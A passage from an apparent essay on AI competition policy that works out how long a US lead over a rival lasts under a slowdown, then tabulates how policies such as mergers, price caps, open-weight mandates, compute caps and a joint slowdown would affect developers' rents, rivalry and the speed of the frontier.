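If American developers slowed to half their present pace, their lead over a rival that kept its pace would shrink by half a month every month, so a four-month lead would last eight months. But the rival may make part of its progress by copying the leader, and that part would slow too. If half of its progress came from copying, the rival would slow to three-quarters of its former pace, and the lead would last 16 months.

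This gives a government some time to negotiate, but the slowdown could not last for years without an agreement or another way to hold the rival back. Amodei favors both talks with China and limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If export limits also halved the rival's pace, the lead would stop shrinking.

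### The policies compared

The table gives the likely direction of each effect on domestic developers, compared with present policy.

| Policy | Current rents | Expected rents | Rivalry | Speed of the frontier | Limit set by rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge developers | Higher | Higher | Weaker | Slower, unless money is the main limit | They may keep the race going |
| Break up a developer | Lower | Lower | Stronger | Uncertain: smaller runs, more haste | They may have larger training runs |
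| Separate AI from a rich parent | Lower | Little change | Little change | Uncertain: more motive, less cash | They may keep their rich parents |
| Cap AI prices | Lower | Lower, unless new models are exempt | Little change | Probably slower | They can charge full prices |
| Require open-weight release | Lower if release is early | Lower | Stronger in sales, weaker in the race to be first | Slower for the leader, faster for followers | They get the models too |
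| Tax excess profits | Lower | Lower | Little change | Slightly slower | They avoid the tax |
| Windfall clause | No change | Lower if profits become enormous | Weaker | Slightly slower | They keep the whole prize |
| Cap training compute | Uncertain | Lower | Shifts to methods and products | Slower | They can build larger models |
| Joint slowdown | Higher at first | Higher only if followers stay out | Weaker in research | Slower, with a possible jump at the end | They catch up within months or a few years |
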